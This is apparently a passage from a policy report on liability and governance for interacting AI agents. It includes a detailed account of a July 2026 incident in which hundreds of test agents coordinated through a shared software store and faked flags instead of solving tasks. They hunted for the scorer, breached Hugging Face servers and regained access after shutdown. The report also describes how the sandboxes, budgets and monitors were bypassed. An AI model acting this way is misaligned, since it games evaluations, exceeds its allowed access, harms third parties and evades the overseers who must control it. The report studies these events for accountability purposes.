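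New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Faster reports could help the authorities stop an incident that spreads between agents, but a developer must first recognise that the events are an incident and that its own model is involved.

### How the instruments compare

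The table separates advice on a specific action from legal force. A recommendation can be precise enough to audit and still bind nobody.

| Instrument | What it applies to | Specific action on interaction | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Organisations that deploy agents | Test agents together; log their interactions | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Design, development and use of agents | Authenticate exchanges; keep a registry and a unified log; record delegation | No |
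| Solomon | Organisations whose agents meet others | Evaluate agents as a system; agree on rules before contact | No |
| NIST's initiative, as ANSI describes it | Future standards, protocols and research | None in the launch plan | No |
| Berkeley profile | Risk management for agents | Include multi-agent systems in the risk process | No |
| OWASP Top 10 | Security of agent applications | Apply countermeasures to insecure messages, cascades and rogue agents | No |
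| Developers' safety policies | Mainly the capabilities of a model | Varies; thresholds usually concern one model | Voluntary, but California can enforce a large developer's published framework |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | None specifically for groups of agents | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | None specifically for groups of agents | Yes, from January 2027 |

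## Who answers for harm that several agents cause together?

Liability law determines who pays after something goes wrong, unlike safety frameworks and testing duties, which apply beforehand. The victim usually has to connect a loss to a careless act or a defective product, which is difficult when several agents contributed and each did what its developer intended.

### Three agents and a burst pipe

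Suppose a homeowner uses a household agent from company X. Before a week away in January, she asks it to look after the house and keep the heating bill low. X's agent finds an energy-saving agent from company Y in a public directory and gives it control of the heating. Y's engineers set their agent to take forecasts from company Z's weather agent and to turn the heating off on any night when the forecast is above 2°C.

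Z's agent reports 3°C, the correct average for the next 24 hours. Y's agent treats the figure as the lowest temperature of the night and turns the heating off. The temperature falls to −6°C, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water causes €20,000 of damage.

Each agent met its specification. X's agent was supposed to find a cheap service that could control the heating, Y's to apply the 2°C rule to the forecast it received, and Z's to report accurate averages. But the flood would not have happened if X's agent had picked a better service, if Y's had asked for the overnight low, or if Z's had labelled its figure as an average.

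### Negligence and shared fault

To win a negligence claim, the homeowner must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. Under California's version of this rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to *AB 316* (2025), the state legislature's analysis of a bill on AI. She cannot sue the agents, because software is not a legal person. According to a UK legal note that Mondaq published about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, courts are likely to apply the usual tests of duty, breach and causation to the organisations around an agent.

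Meeting a specification is not a complete defence, because a company can be careless in what it specifies. The homeowner's best claim is probably against Y, since a company that controls heating should know the difference between an average and a minimum. She could also argue that X should have checked any service before giving it control of her heating. Her claim against Z is the weakest, because Z's figure was accurate and Z may not have known what Y used it for.

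If a court finds that all three companies took reasonable care, her negligence claim fails. This is more likely when the combination of agents is unusual, because a company is rarely careless for failing to prevent something it could not have foreseen. Courts in many common-law countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the company that overpaid for its laptops would depend mainly on its contracts.

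When two or more companies are at fault for the same damage, many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to Y, 30% to X and 20% to Z, and Z is bankrupt. The homeowner can collect €20,000 from Y. Y can then recover €6,000 from X but has to bear most or all of Z's €4,000. If each company owed only its own share, the homeowner would receive €16,000.

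Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026, argues that joint liability will be hard to apply because most multi-agent systems don't record what passes between agents. Without such records, she writes, a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court cannot divide the fault. The problem of proof is real, but the problem of dividing fault falls mostly on the companies, because joint and several liability lets the homeowner collect in full before anyone has worked out the shares.

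Courts have sometimes helped victims with the first difficulty too. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his. This approach could help a victim who can prove that every company was careless but not which one caused the damage, though it would not help if none was careless.

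### Authority and sub-agents

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. It has traditionally treated a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, but the companies that run the software can be.

A principal is bound by a contract that its agent had actual authority to make, meaning that the principal had indicated to the agent that the agent could make it. The principal is also bound if it led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. This could apply to the buyer that lowered its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. If the buyer had told the seller only about the first limit, a court could hold it to the purchase.

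Apparent authority works less well along a chain, because it depends on what the principal communicated to the other party. The homeowner and X have never communicated with Z, so if Y fails to pay for Z's forecasts, Z cannot use apparent authority to bill the homeowner or X.

The rules on sub-agents could help the homeowner more. If X has agreed to act for her and appoints Y to do part of the job, Y may be X's sub-agent. X is then responsible to her for Y's misconduct, even if X chose Y carefully. But X's terms of service might state that it only introduces customers to independent suppliers, in which case she would have to pursue a claim against Y herself.

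Employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, and the note from Mondaq explains that this can include wrongs the employer knew nothing about. Srinivasan argues that the rule fails when agents delegate across companies, because nobody authorised the specific actions, but this overstates what the rule requires. The greater obstacles are that Y and Z are independent businesses, not X's employees, and that no court has settled whether the rule applies to software.

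### Who assembled the product?

Under United States product liability law, a company that assembles a product from other companies' parts is liable for defects in the finished product. The maker of a sound part is generally liable only if it took a substantial role in fitting the part into the design. For example, a company that sells a standard motor is not usually liable for a badly designed lawnmower that contains it.

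This rule suits the link between Y and Z. Y's engineers chose Z's forecasts and wrote the 2°C rule, so Y is like the lawnmower company and Z is like the motor company. The link between X and Y is different because X's agent chose Y's agent during the task. Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes somebody selected a fixed set of parts in advance, so a court would have to decide whether X had "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. If the court decides that X had not, the combination has no manufacturer, and X can argue that its own agent was sound when considered alone. US courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product for this purpose.

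### California's AB 316

California has removed one defence that all three companies might otherwise try. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

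The section does not create a new ground for liability. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or another wrong. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Srinivasan writes that the law does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. The law's wording suggests that they all do, because X, Y and Z each developed an agent that allegedly contributed to the flood. The law does leave open how to divide the loss. X can blame Y for misreading the forecast, Y can blame Z for failing to label it, and Z can reply that its figure was correct. The law permits all these arguments because none of them depends on an AI acting autonomously.

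In California, each wrongdoer can be made to pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as repair bills, but owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress. If one company is bankrupt, the victim cannot recover that company's share of the non-economic losses.

Courts will also have to distinguish the permitted argument about foreseeability from the forbidden one about autonomy, though the two can be similar. X may argue that no careful company could have foreseen what would follow when X's agent chose Y's agent, but not that X should escape liability because its agent made that choice by itself. The foreseeability argument becomes more plausible as more agents join the chain.

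### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The homeowner would have a better claim under EU law because she would not need to show that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause to individuals. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

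The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May 2026 by changing the date in the new directive to 8 December. Agents placed on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules unless a later update modifies them substantially. For some years, one chain could therefore contain some agents covered by the old directive and others covered by the new one.

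A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A product that meets its specification can still be defective, because a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Y's agent looks defective by this standard, since it relied on an outside forecast without checking what the figure meant.

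Z has two possible defences. The directive does not treat information as a product, so Z could argue that it supplied only a number. But a digital service can count as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the European Union gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. A weather feed for a heating agent is very similar. Z's second defence is better. A component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the product that uses the component, which seems to be true here.

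X answers for Y's defect if Y's agent was a component within X's control. A manufacturer controls a component if it connects the component itself, or authorises or consents to the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component does not count as consent. X would argue that it did no more than this. The homeowner would reply that X performed the connection, because X's own software made it. It is unclear from the directive who is right, since its examples involve companies that arrange or approve a connection themselves.

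Even if X wins that argument, she can claim that X's agent was itself defective because it gave an unsuitable service control of her heating. A recital (an explanatory statement in the directive's preamble) supports this claim. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the whole amount from any of them, and the companies' contracts cannot limit that person's rights. A liable company owes the same amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage.

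### Evidence and presumptions

The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Once she has shown enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including its logs. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

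If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the injured person even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. A company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules still apply to one product at a time. If the evidence shows that exactly one of the three agents was defective, but not which one, each has a one-in-three chance of being the defective one. If a court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, the presumption fails against all three companies, even though one of their products certainly caused the flood.

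The directive requires defendants to disclose evidence but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The homeowner may therefore have to sue X, Y and Z together to see all three logs. If Z's agent is free open-source software released outside any business, the directive does not apply to it. Y would then also be liable for faults in Z's software, because Y built it into a commercial product.

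The directive also covers a narrow range of damage. It compensates for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. If the water had destroyed a company's stock, the company could not claim under the directive. Nor could the company that overpaid for its laptops or the deaf applicant who lost an interview after one hiring agent passed data to another.

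### How far have member states got?

The directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

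Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October on a bill to modernise product liability law, and a press release from the same week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill had passed. The law applies from 9 December and expressly covers AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on the technology site ifun.de.

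The outcome of a case about interacting agents could depend on which country's law applies. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company might use this defence for an emergent failure that no available test would have revealed, but states can opt out of the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft omits it, while Germany and at least eight other states have chosen to keep it.

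They also describe different approaches to disclosure. Denmark's draft lets a court order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information, whereas Finland's only lets the court decide how the company presents evidence it already has. That could matter in a case like the flood, where someone would have to combine three companies' logs into one timeline. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive for the presumption about excessive difficulty. The directive does not expressly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is valid.

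### Can software identify the agent at fault?

Companies can also use AI to analyse their logs. To test how well language models do this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and developers built the other by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

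The study calls an error "decisive" if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. When a log contained several decisive errors, the earliest counted as the cause.

The researchers then had a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, search the logs for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table gives each method's average accuracy across both types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

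| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No single method was best at identifying both the agent and the step, and the one that was best for agents did worse than chance for steps. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell close to zero. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did not do consistently better. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may be more accurate.

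Later researchers have tried other methods on the same logs. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapts a technique for finding bugs in ordinary programs, and *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses causal inference. *StepFinder* (2026) trains on additional failures that a language model generates, in which the same team of agents makes a different mistake.

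Better accuracy on these logs would not by itself resolve a lawsuit. The definition of a decisive error resembles the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act, but the experts had to choose one cause, while a court can find several. If the experts treated all three agents' actions in the flood as mistakes, they would have to name X's agent because it acted first, even though Y seems most at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer set of test cases, also assigns each failure to one agent and one step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead collects several experts' views of the same failure, which is closer to what a court hears when experts disagree.

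Zhang and colleagues found their methods more reliable across many failures than in single cases. Over many failures of the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. This helps an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it is less useful to a judge who has to decide who caused a particular flood.

### Could the group itself be liable?

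If no company was careless and no single product was defective, nobody can be held responsible for the harm from the flood. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman interviewed in *Q&A* (2026), helped develop a theory of group agency that suggests one way to close such gaps. He argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right, and that companies and churches were the first artificial agents.

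To be an agent, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment to pursue them. List's counterexample is a crowd moving through a public space, which may show emergent patterns but is not an agent.

The law already applies this idea to corporations. A company can be liable for harm even if no employee, manager or director is, and it pays from its own assets. Some countries have extended this from civil to criminal liability. List thinks corporations offer a template for AI, though he does not claim that everything about them carries over.

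The three agents in the flood do not seem to form a group agent. They had no shared representation of the weather, since Y's agent and Z's agent used the same figure to mean different things. They also had no common goal and were connected for only one task. The two sellers' agents that keep laptop prices high are a harder case, because an observer could describe the pair as pursuing high profits. But each would undercut the other if that were more profitable, which suggests that they have separate goals.

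A more organised swarm could meet all three conditions. Suppose one company runs 200 research agents that keep a shared record of their findings, divide up a common task and use tools to complete it. The record is a representation, the task provides a goal, and the tools let the swarm act. But victims can already sue the company, so they have the least need for group agency in the cases it fits best. It might help victims if nobody could identify the operator, or if the operator had gone bankrupt.

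It is also unclear what a court could take from a swarm. A corporation owns assets, continues to exist after a judgment, and has managers who want to avoid another fine. A swarm owns nothing unless someone gives it money, and its operator can delete it and start a copy. Shutting down the underlying model would also punish every other customer. A court would need something more specific to take away, such as a deposit the operator pays before launch or the swarm's permission to use a marketplace.

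Separate legal status could even leave victims worse off. If the law made a swarm solely liable and required a deposit of €5,000, the homeowner would have no claim for the other €15,000. Her lawyers would prefer to sue the operator. The question may soon matter in practice. Franklin told List that Argentina's government was considering legal status for companies run by AI.

### Would strict liability or insurance avoid the problem?

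A simpler reply is that victims need compensation even when no one can settle who was responsible, so a legislature could make one company pay whether or not it was at fault. Srinivasan suggests a milder version, in which the developer of the agent that delegates the work would bear primary responsibility unless it could show otherwise. The homeowner would then sue X, the only company she knows. X could restrict which services its agent may use and contractually require their providers to share losses.

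The European Union's directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly, but it still requires a defect. Without that requirement, company X might have to pay for a flood caused entirely by company Y's mistake. X could try to recover the money from Y, but it would need evidence of what Y's agent did. The companies, rather than the victim, would then have to work out who was responsible, which is an improvement because they have the logs. This would help less among agents that deal with each other as equals, because nobody delegated the task and the law has no obvious first company to hold liable.

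Insurance would also get the homeowner paid sooner. Her insurer could compensate her, take over her claim and pursue the companies itself. But the insurer has to price the risk, which is harder when agents share a fault.

Suppose 1,000 insured homes each have a 1% chance per year of a €20,000 flood caused by their heating agents. If the floods are independent, the insurer pays about €200,000 in a typical year. If all the homes use the same agent and flood together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €20 million in a bad one. It then needs far larger reserves and may refuse to offer cover.

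Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing insurance policies cover the directive's wider liability for software, and which losses they exclude. The directive requires the Commission to report by 9 December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

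## What happened when existing rules met a real swarm of agents?

The burst pipe and the laptop purchase are invented examples, but in July 2026 about 700 AI agents did cause harm together. OpenAI was running them internally to test how well its models could hack, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so the attack shows how safeguards for single agents performed once the agents found each other. However, OpenAI had switched some of those safeguards off for the test.

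### What the agents did

The ExploitGym test has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had disabled the filters that its public products use to block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

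Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all downloaded software from the same internal store, and on the evening of 8 July one agent used it to post a request for help that others could see. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved.

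Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the exchange became organised. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them on. Agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had signed a message. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the group.

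The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected OpenAI's scoring software to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for information about the scorer, including on Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

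The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help the group (an agent could have several reasons). They conclude that the scorer mattered more. If they are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

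### One refusal and no warnings

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part at all. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. The group's conventions could therefore restrain an agent, but more often the group encouraged it to continue. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

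No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. The agents did not act independently, because nearly all ran on the same model and they read the same messages. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, at least one alert would have been 99.9% likely. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. A test that showed a single agent evidence of other agents' hacking might have revealed beforehand that agents would not report it.

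### How reliable is the investigation?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators write that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions.

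METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The biggest weakness is in the analysis. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave much of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Agents that run on the same model as the agents they check may also share their faults, as with the bank's five fraud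 detectors.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, which agents made while practising how to fake their records. The ones the investigators found were small and obvious, but better fakes would have been harder to notice.

These limits affect some findings more than others. To check how complete their data were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable. The agents' motives are less certain, because an AI system classified them and the investigators had little time to check its work.

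### Safeguards that assumed separate agents

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. But the sandboxes all connected to the same software store, and an agent could leave a message there using only its ordinary permission to install software. This permission was harmless for an agent working alone, but it let a large group of agents communicate.

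OpenAI's limits on how long each agent could work had a similar weakness, because nothing limited a project that could pass from one agent to the next. The agent that started the message board had a limited budget. When a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first sent it a file of notes, and the second continued the work.

Stopping the agents did not fully stop the project either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. To end the activity, OpenAI had to remove both the agents and what they had left behind. It reported that it had shut down all work with the attacking model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

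Attributing actions to individual agents was also difficult at first, because many research agents shared one credential until early July. OpenAI could later reconstruct much of what happened because it held the agents' transcripts, but an outside company with only the store's access records would have had much less evidence.

Finally, a test of one agent would have underestimated what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. This supports testing many copies of a model together, though the investigators did not run a single agent for comparison.

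### Failures that did not depend on numbers

Other problems would have been dangerous even with only one agent. On 8 May, before the first message board existed, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions. Five days later, another agent used a Hugging Face credential it had found exposed online. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the attacking model for cheating or for using tools it was not supposed to, which made both behaviours more common. Ordinary tests of a single agent could check for them.

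OpenAI was also not using some of its strongest safeguards. Its systems for checking agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct mainly covered internal coding work, not research tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this estimate, and the company made it after learning what to look for. It is plausible, though, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote "There is a shared message board" in its reasoning, so a monitor that read only that agent's transcript could have discovered the whole group. Such monitoring would not work with agents that concealed their reasoning.

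The usual instructions and software around OpenAI's products might also have helped. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that these measures could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

People also missed several chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these failures, which OpenAI's own report sets out in detail:

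| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
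| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

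The June alert was a missed chance partly because responders did not think about the agents as a group. They knew the agents were sending each other messages but did not treat this as a reason to stop the test. The other missed chances had more familiar causes. Warnings did not reach the people who could act on them, and the company resumed testing before it understood what had happened.

Most of OpenAI's planned changes would also make sense for a single agent: tighter network controls, wider monitoring and clearer authority to stop a test. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Two changes deal specifically with groups. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, and to train models to resist messages from unverified sources. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging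 Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes outside security specialists who say OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Rules written for single AI systems often require testing before release. In this case, the testing itself caused the harm, so it is less clear how laws about products on the market apply.

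OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although Hennis doubts that it was required to. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians consider this attack reportable under the AI Act, but they argued on the legal website Lawfare in October 2026 that future incidents may not be.

The July attack is a relatively easy case because it harmed an outside company and some of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale. OpenAI could have argued more strongly that it owed no report if the agents had damaged only its own systems, or if all of them had run on the unreleased model. Neither fact has much to do with how dangerous the agents were. The group that gained administrator access in June, for example, had already shown much of the same behaviour.

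The reporting rules could reveal some of this history. According to act legal, a developer should include patterns connected to a serious incident, such as data on near misses. But this information comes with a report about an incident, so the AI Office might learn of the warnings from May and June only after someone had been harmed.

The main legal dispute concerns research. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. But the duties in Article 55 extend to risks that arise from a model's development (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A broad exemption would leave a gap where companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, but a narrow one could discourage the tests that reveal what a model can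 do.

Hugging Face has few ways to complain under the Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate channel covers those duties, but only companies that build systems on the model can use it. An anonymous tool for insiders could help an employee who had noticed the message board, but not the company that the agents attacked.

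### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the attack. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the office had asked AI companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient.

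The requests to Anthropic concerned its Claude models, which had accessed three organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration that gave the models real internet access. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, so serious harm to outsiders doesn't require a swarm.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

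Even counting the incidents is hard when a group of agents is involved. OpenAI could count the events from May to July as one long incident, several separate breaches, or hundreds of agents' individual actions. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object to guidance that assumes a single occurrence, and their objection applies here too.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide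 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The response in the United States

The attack fell below the threshold for a mandatory report under California's incident-reporting rules, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is a significant gap in a law written for the largest AI developers, because hundreds of agents had acted outside their developer's control for days. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating, but gave no details.

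GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. METR and Redwood Research could examine the July attack because OpenAI invited them and gave them access. Another company could refuse, or agree to fewer questions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) similarly describes a system in which companies decide how, when and what to report, while governments demand change.

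### One company ran all the attacking agents

OpenAI controlled every agent in the attack, so this was a case of singular governance, where rules for single systems should work best. The company could read all the transcripts, change the shared store and order every agent to stop. It did not do so in time, which shows that authority over a group is not enough if nobody watches the group. The case did not test how the same rules would perform among agents from different companies.

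The agents were also unusually alike. Most ran on the same model, their tasks were similar, and they gained little by competing with each other. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate and given some agents very large budgets. Agents that bargain for rival companies might share less and betray each other more often, or they might find different reasons to cooperate. We can't estimate from a single incident how often ordinary agents would behave this way.

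The contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face gives a small indication of what changes when no one controls both sides. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but the two companies did not connect it to OpenAI's agents until 20 July, when they compared the credentials and account that each had found. That connection depended on both companies being willing to share evidence. A rule that every agent must carry an identifier might not have helped, because the agents used other people's credentials.

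If the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 70 companies with ten agents each, each company would have held only a small part of the record. A company that stopped its ten agents would have left the other 690 running. Investigators would have needed access to records from all 70 companies to reconstruct the attack.

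## How do rules move between technologies and jurisdictions, and what gets lost?

Lawmakers usually adapt existing laws. The EU AI Act, whose reporting duties lawyers have tried to apply to OpenAI's swarm, took much of its structure from laws on products such as lifts and medical devices. Some governments have since borrowed from the Act. Borrowing saves time, and lawmakers can see how an older rule has worked. But whoever wrote the rule had particular institutions or machines in mind, and it may not work where those are missing.

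### Why governments adopt each other's rules

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another policy diffusion. The standard account comes from Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, who distinguish four mechanisms:

- Learning: a government adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- Economic competition: a government considers how its neighbours' rules affect its own economy. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can easily go to the next town.
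- Coercion: a more powerful government or institution pressures a government to act, or forbids it to.
- Imitation: a government copies another that it wants to resemble, without asking whether the policy works.

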